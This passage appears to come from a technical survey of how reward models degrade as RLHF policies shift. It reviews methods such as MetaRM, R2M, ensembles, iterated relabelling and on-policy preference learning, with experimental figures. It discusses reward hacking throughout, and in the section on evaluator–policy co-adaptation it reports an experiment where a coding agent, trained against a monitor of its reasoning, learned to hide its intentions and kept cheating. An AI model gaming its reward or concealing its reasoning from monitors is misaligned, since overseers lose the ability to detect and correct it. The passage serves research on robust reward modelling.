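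A developer could also train a classifier to distinguish old responses from the policy's and estimate the ratio from its predictions, as statisticians do in similar problems. The classifier would easily tell a 2022 chatbot's responses from a 2026 one's, but if it separates them almost perfectly, the weights become extreme and the effective sample size tiny. Weighting by responses also cannot correct for a change in the labelling rule, because the derivation assumes that the probability of a label given the responses stays the same and therefore cancels.

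### Synthetic preferences from the policy's own responses

Unlabelled responses from the current policy show what kinds of responses the reward model must score accurately, regardless of who wrote the old data. Because they don't indicate which response is better, each method that uses them needs some substitute for a label.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) start with a normal round of reward modelling and PPO. They then generate ten responses to each prompt with the trained policy, retrain the reward model using these responses, and train a new policy from the fine-tuned starting model.

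In one version, another language model groups the ten responses by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, the method uses its highest-scoring member as the preferred response and a random response from another group as the rejected one. The method therefore treats the policy's most common answer as correct. This is plausible for a question such as why the sky is blue, where 60% of the responses agreed. Open-ended prompts usually don't produce a group that large. For a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad, the largest group held only 20% of the responses, so the method created no pair.

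The other version adds no labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. The aim is to discard superficial differences, but this can also discard differences in quality, which a reward model has to detect. Only the ordinary loss on the old preference pairs counteracts this.

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy, PPO won 46.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 chat instructions. The shared-representation version won 49.1% and the synthetic-preference version 50.2%. The larger gain, 3.4 points, is about equal to the margin of error on a single win rate. With human judges, that gain was 2.3 points.

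The synthetic labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators only 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the reward model's own ranking of two responses and 52% for the policy's verdicts. The synthetic preferred responses were also longer on average, at 510 characters against 449, so the method could strengthen a bias towards length.

Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the synthetic-preference version and found that it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summarization with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied widely between runs.

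### Wider gaps between scores

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after PPO, their reward model gave nearly equal scores to most pairs of responses from the policy, a problem related to low reward variance. Their method, MetaRM, trains the reward model to separate such responses more clearly while still learning from the old labels.

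Each training step begins with several unlabelled responses from the policy to the same prompt. MetaRM averages σ(|r(A) − r(B)|) over pairs of these responses. This average rises as the scores move apart, and MetaRM temporarily changes the reward model's parameters to increase it. It then calculates the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of old preference pairs using the changed parameters. The gradient of that loss is used to update the original parameters. To a first approximation, this favours parameters at which learning the old preferences also widens the score gaps between new responses.

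The measure of separation does not depend on which response scores higher. In the length example, doubling the slope would widen the score gaps between responses longer than 300 words but leave them all ranked wrongly. MetaRM relies on the old labels to get the order right, so it should work best where the reward model ranks new responses correctly but scores them too close together.

Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, on 100 prompts per task. On helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred MetaRM's responses to ordinary PPO's 67% of the time and PPO's 5% of the time, with the rest tied. On summaries, they preferred MetaRM's 54% of the time and PPO's 27%. These figures are for MetaRM's best round of repeated training, so some of the advantage may come from the extra rounds and from picking the best one. On unfamiliar prompts from other datasets, MetaRM's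 lead on helpfulness was smaller, at 39% to 18%.

Repeating the process also helped only up to a point. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by GPT-4, was 39% in round one, then 62%, 73% and 67%. On summaries, it peaked in round four. Accuracy on held-out old pairs stayed about the same as with ordinary training, so a developer tracking only that accuracy would not have known when to stop.

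A related method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses during PPO. This sped up training and improved results on a separate evaluation set.

### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text. These are the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for each token, and they change as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, which suggests that the states contain information about quality.

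R2M adds a small attention module that extracts information from the policy's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's summary of the response. The combination relies mostly on the summary early in training and more on the hidden states later. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to a prompt and uses the reward model's own ranking as the label. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and an extra term that discourages near-uniform scores. This training takes little computation because it updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

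The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The chat column gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The other column gives win rates for summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
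|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M with its new parts left untrained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The third row shows the danger of training a model on its own rankings, which improved chat results but lowered summary results by more than eight points. R2M uses the same kind of label but gets better results, which suggests that the gain comes from the hidden states. The chat win rate fell to 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, which supports this explanation.

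R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment, a surprising gain for a method without new labels. But UltraFeedback's responses are old, so the figure does not measure accuracy on the policy's own outputs. If the reward model consistently ranks a bad response first, R2M's training pairs repeat the mistake, so hidden states can help only as far as they improve the initial ranking.

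### Ensembles and cautious scores

Instead of correcting the reward model, a developer can train several and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the order of the data and the initial values of the scoring layer. They compared the average of the five scores with the lowest score and with the average minus a multiple of the variance. In this made-up example, the multiple is 0.5:

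| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

B has the higher average score, but three of the five models may be overrating it. Both cautious rules rank A higher. These rules make sense only if the models' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee.

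Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design but flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to do this without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

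Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they do not share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained language models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes every member made similar mistakes.

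Ensemble members trained on the same data are likely to share errors. Suppose five linear reward models learn from responses of 50 to 250 words in the length example and end up with slopes between 0.028 and 0.030 points per word. They all score a 500-word response above a 300-word one, by 5.6 to 6.0 points. Even the lowest estimate is badly wrong, yet the small spread makes the estimates look reliable. A bias in the labels, such as a preference for refusals in a harmlessness dataset, also affects every member in the same way. Training each member on a different source in a merged collection would make their errors less alike, but the members would then also disagree because of different labelling rules, and each would have less data.

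Ensembles also take more compute to run, since every member has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three reward models with one network that has three scoring layers, and reports similar gold scores in PPO. Weight averaging reduces the compute further, because developers fine-tune several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters into a single model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averaged six models, as the method's inventors recommended. Averaging can smooth out differences between training runs, but it cannot remove a preference that all the models share. In the experiments of *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the reward models favoured biased responses, a weight-averaged model did too, and PPO made the bias more common.

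A stronger KL penalty is the simplest form of caution, but the evidence on how strong to make it is mixed. Coste and colleagues needed a heavy penalty to prevent overoptimisation with single reward models, while Ackermann and colleagues got better policies by loosening it. Differences in setup may explain this. Coste and colleagues' main PPO experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, 46,000 prompts and, in many runs, noisy labels. Ackermann and colleagues used reward models with about a billion parameters, 278,000 pairs and no added noise, so their policies could probably move further before the scores became misleading. In both studies the old responses came from the policy's own starting model, so neither result shows how strong the penalty should be with a merged collection.

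## Adding fresh labels to an old collection

Corrections without new labels can only use information already in the old pairs. A team with some money for annotation can instead label pairs of responses from its current policy and add them to the collection. This approach predates RLHF for chatbots, and some of the best evidence for it still comes from those early results.

### Early evidence for fresh comparisons

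Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People compared clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and the researchers kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. In one ablation, they instead gathered every comparison at the start of training. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels for the ablations, so annotator mistakes could not affect the results.

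When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on early clips and then kept it fixed, it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training. But the agent could barely play in those early clips, so the distribution shift was far larger than the one between two competent language models.

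Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied the idea to chatbots in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They retrained their reward models and policies about once a week, each time adding comparisons of the latest models' responses to the existing data. They had found that their reward models were less reliable when both responses scored highly, because few training pairs compared two good answers.

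They also compared two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only the initial collection, while the second used an even split of initial comparisons, comparisons of responses chosen by rejection sampling, and comparisons from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Extra data cannot explain this result. But the newer responses were also better, so the test does not separate the benefit of training on responses like the policy's from the benefit of training on good ones.

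Among the early examples, Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a merged collection. The team started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, including HH-RLHF and over a million from StackExchange, then collected 1.4 million of their own in weekly batches. They kept the public data because it did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

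Meta used a different data mixture for each of its two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness pairs and an equal amount of other data. About a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, which made that model more accurate on pairs where both responses were safe.

On Meta's helpfulness test pairs, the helpfulness model scored 63.2%, GPT-4 scored 58.6%, and the OpenAssistant project's reward model, trained on public data, scored 53.8%. The OpenAssistant model was much smaller than Meta's, so the difference in data explains only part of the gap between them.

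Accuracy on these pairs rose over successive batches at every model size and had not levelled off by the end. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy without exposure to the latest policy's responses, but the batch figures do not separate this effect from the growth of the dataset. As the policies improved, annotators also rated the two responses as nearly equal more often. The helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of pairs with a "significantly better" response and 54.7% of those with a "negligibly better" one. Accuracy can therefore be lower on a later batch even if the reward model has improved.

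### Keeping, sampling or discarding earlier rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of combining old and new preference pairs over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. They then trained a new reward model on the accumulated data and a policy against that model for 6,000 PPO steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

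The researchers tested three sets of training pairs:

| Training pairs | Number in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Large improvement over round one |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Everything collected so far | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

With the first round's reward model, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. All three strategies prevented this collapse by round four. Keeping all the preference data was already ahead of the other two strategies in round two. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every strategy.

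Average scores understate the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the difference between the two distributions grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, even when the average scores were close.

The strategy of keeping everything also used four times as much data, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to the larger dataset. This explanation is plausible because Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and only the strategy of keeping everything used more than that.

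The two strategies with 1,000 pairs give a fairer comparison. By round four, three-quarters of the sampled set came from earlier rounds, yet it did at least as well as an entirely fresh set. One likely reason is that each new policy restarted from the same fine-tuned model, so its early responses resembled those in the first round and changed only later. A reward model trained only on the latest responses would have had little data like those early responses.

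Restarting was important. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, because the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues successfully continued from the latest policy, but their reward models had learned from about 278,000 pairs, so their policies probably had less overoptimisation to recover from.

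Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping old reward models instead of old data. Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models trained so far worked about as well as using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as keeping all the data. This could help a team that has downloaded a good reward model but doesn't have the pairs it was trained on.

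More rounds of retraining may not produce a stable reward model. A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on responses from a policy optimised against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO does not generally meet this condition, because a slightly higher score for one style can make that style dominant.

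### A small fresh set in a large collection

All four rounds used the same labeller and the same number of pairs. A public collection may follow different labelling rules and be far larger than the fresh set. If a team adds 5,000 fresh pairs to 500,000 old ones and weights all pairs equally, the fresh pairs supply only about 1% of the training loss, and the reward model will usually learn the old rule where the two sets conflict.

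The team could give each fresh pair more weight, at the cost of more noise:

| Weight of each fresh pair | Fresh share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 505,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 302,500 |
| 100 | 50% | 19,800 |

Unlike importance weights, these weights reflect which data the team trusts more. Meta's equal split for its helpfulness model did less harm because Meta had over a million pairs of its own. Another option is to train on the old collection first and the fresh pairs afterwards. The WorldPM results support this order, since forum pretraining helped most when the second dataset was small, though Nemotron-Cascade found no lasting benefit with 82,000 good pairs.

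When the labelling rule stays the same, replacing only part of an old collection with fresh data can provide most of the benefit of replacing it all. In the earlier experiment that mixed UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from a Pythia policy, replacing the old pairs for half the prompts gave nearly three-quarters of the accuracy gain from full replacement.

### Reward models updated during policy training

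Some recent methods update the reward model after every batch of policy training instead of waiting for a new round. People cannot label responses that quickly, so these methods need an automatic source of labels.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, get theirs from critiques that people have already written. The policy in their setup is itself a generative reward model, which compares two responses and writes a critique before choosing one. Training it only to choose correctly is unreliable because it can guess the right response and give bad reasons. They therefore train a second model, which they call MetaRM, to score the critiques. (It is unrelated to the earlier MetaRM by Dou and colleagues.)

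When the policy writes a new critique of a HelpSteer3 pair, another language model extracts the main points from both the new critique and the human one and measures how much they overlap. A critique with high overlap counts as good. This test was right on 42 of 49 hand-checked examples. At each step, MetaRM first learns from the new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs and then scores critiques on datasets that have no human critiques.

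A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but gradually became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. Training with the updated version also produced better policies. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took 196 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for training on correct choices alone. One human critique can help label any number of new outputs, whereas an ordinary preference label applies only to the two responses the annotator saw.

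In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried training without MetaRM, rewarding critique quality on the HelpSteer3 pairs and only the correct choice on the others. This did worse than rewarding only the correct choice on all pairs, which they attribute to the conflict between the two reward signals.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, use automatic answer checkers for mathematics problems. Their reward model scores a partly finished solution on how likely it is to end in a correct answer. That depends on the policy finishing it, since the same start may be promising for a strong policy but hopeless for a weak one. Old labels can therefore become wrong when the policy changes, even if the text is identical, so refreshing them matters more for this method than for an ordinary preference model.

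Fresh labels can be badly unbalanced, because a policy may solve an easy problem almost every time. The method weights each correct solution by the share of incorrect ones and each incorrect solution by the share of correct ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.1 and each incorrect one gets 0.9, so both groups have the same total weight (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9).

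An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy averaged 33.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when the checker supplied the only reward, and 36.3% when the reward model was added. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from updating the reward model. Neither method collects new human preferences, so their results may not carry over to open-ended chat.

### When the reward model and policy drift together

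Updating a reward model helps only if the new labels contain information that it lacks. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating B, but people prefer B. The effect of training on this pair depends on the source of the label:

| Label for "A beats B" | Gradient | Effect on A's lead |
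|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability, 0.7 | 0 | None |
| The model's own ranking, 1 | −0.3 | Grows |
| The human preference, 0 | 0.7 | Shrinks |

Training on its own ranking can therefore strengthen the model's mistake on this pair but cannot reverse it directly.

An AI judge provides labels from outside the reward model, but it may share that model's biases. If both overrate confident answers, the policy becomes more confident, the judge rates its answers highly, and the next reward model learns the same bias from more examples. The judge and reward model would then agree more often while the answers got worse.

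The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this process evaluator–policy co-adaptation and argues that the evaluator and the policy can end up with the same blind spots. The argument is conceptual, and the evidence cited for it is indirect. In one cited experiment, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning to catch cheating. When they made the monitor part of the training signal, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The experiment shows a policy adapting to an evaluator, but it doesn't show the two drifting together.

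In the four-round experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds, as expected when the labeller stays fixed and independent of the proxy. But the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect drift away from human preferences. A team that uses an AI judge can check for such drift by having people label a small random sample of the latest policy's responses in every round. Human labels on old responses would miss a problem that appears only in new ones.

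### On-policy pairs for the policy itself

A reward model may need labels on the policy's own responses to score them accurately. Separately, a policy may learn better from its own responses than from stored ones, even if the reward model was trained on neither. Much of the evidence for "on-policy data" concerns the policy's training pairs and is little help in deciding which pairs to train the reward model on.

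Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training that started from the same preference data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a gold model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets, and trained the offline policy directly on the resulting pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses. They trained both policies with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss.

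Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The preference model received no new gold labels, so the advantage came from how the policy was trained. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result rules out such a gap only under ideal conditions.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. The policy improved little on most datasets, so a wider range of responses was not enough. Performance held up when they shuffled the pairs only slightly, which suggests that training pairs can come from a slightly earlier version of the policy. But with a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response, training on shuffled pairs largely matched online training, so the importance of the pairs' order depends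 on the algorithm.

The researchers also had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. These responses were much better than the original ones, but an offline policy trained on the pairs still won few comparisons. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the policy's starting model. Offline training also tended to lower the probability of preferred responses, because the loss can still decrease if the probability of rejected responses falls further.

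Tang and colleagues found that the preference model became less accurate on the online policy's responses as the policy moved away from the original data, though it remained more accurate than the policies used as classifiers. They suggest that this decline partly explains the eventual overoptimisation, but they did not test whether fresh gold labels would have prevented it.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical explanation for the advantage of on-policy DPO. Each update brings the policy closer to the target policy, so its next responses cover the target better and their labels are more informative. If C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, R limits how far apart their parameters can be, and ε is the acceptable error, the required numbers of pairs grow roughly as

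offline: C / ε²

on-policy: the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R² / ε².

Ignoring constants, C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1 give 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 on-policy. The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound. The theorem also requires every on-policy batch to be large enough to make up for the poor initial coverage.

The theory assumes a simple class of policies and an exact labeller for every new pair. Both the pairs and their preference labels are new, so the result does not cover sampling new responses from the policy and scoring them with an old reward model. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

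Results from multilingual DPO are less favourable to online training. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had language models write 64 responses per prompt and scored them with a fixed Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They trained each model on pairs of its own high- and low-scoring responses. They also trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, on responses from the 3-billion-parameter aya model, scored the same way.

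Training EuroLLM on all seven languages together raised its average score by about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya's. The difference was larger in some settings where EuroLLM was trained on each language separately. For Italian, its own responses raised the score by 3.6 points, while aya's lowered it by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the origin of the responses matters more than their quality, but the outside responses came from a much smaller model, so the experiment does not fully separate origin from quality.

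In another test on Danish, DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6 points, while an online version that kept sampling and scoring new responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The researchers suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases. They call the result only suggestive, because it covers one language and the online version sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

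The Skywork model was trained almost entirely on English pairs, most of them containing other models' responses, yet using its scores to select pairs improved both policies in most settings. A reward model can thus be useful without labels on the policy's own responses, at least for one round of selecting pairs, which is an easier test than longer training against it.

### Choosing which pairs to label

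A team that can afford only a few thousand new labels should collect them on prompts that the policy will see in training, because these pairs are more useful than another general-purpose set. The responses should come from the current policy and, if training will restart from an earlier model, from that model too.

Random pairs rarely include the reward model's most damaging errors. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a bad style of answer that appears in 2% of the policy's responses. Among 1,000 random pairs, about 40 would contain an example. If the team samples 16 responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random, the style would appear in about 276 of 1,000 pairs, because 1 − 0.98^16 is about 0.276. Annotators would see the overrated answers before policy training makes them common. This also adds pairs in the high-scoring region, where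 Anthropic's data had been sparse.

Another way to choose which pairs to label is to look for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Christiano and colleagues selected the pairs on which their models' predictions varied most, but on some tasks this did worse than random selection. The models may disagree because the two responses are about equally good, and then another label adds little information. They may also all make the same mistake on a pair, and then the method never selects it. Skywork's error-driven retrieval avoids this second problem by starting from predictions known to disagree with human labels, but it needs some human labels to begin with.

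Kim and colleagues suggest choosing half of the new pairs for coverage and drawing the other half from the current policy. Their method represents each response by a list of numerical features and picks a distribution of responses that limits how uncertain any response's reward can be. For example, if nearly all the existing pairs compare long answers, it would add comparisons involving short ones. Under their assumptions, two rounds of labelling are enough, however poor the initial coverage. Computing such a distribution for a real language model is difficult because the set of possible responses is enormous and the features change during training.

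Their analysis also implies that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the largest batches of labels should come at the start, when coverage is worst, and at the end, when the aim is precision. A team that spends its whole budget before training begins cannot correct errors that appear only under later policies.

Some labels should still go to randomly chosen pairs that stay out of training. Testing only on pairs that look difficult underestimates the reward model's ordinary accuracy, and testing only on pairs with obvious winners overestimates it. A random sample of 500 takes a large share of a 2,000-label budget, but it lets the team check whether training on the other 1,500 improved the reward model on the responses it has to score.
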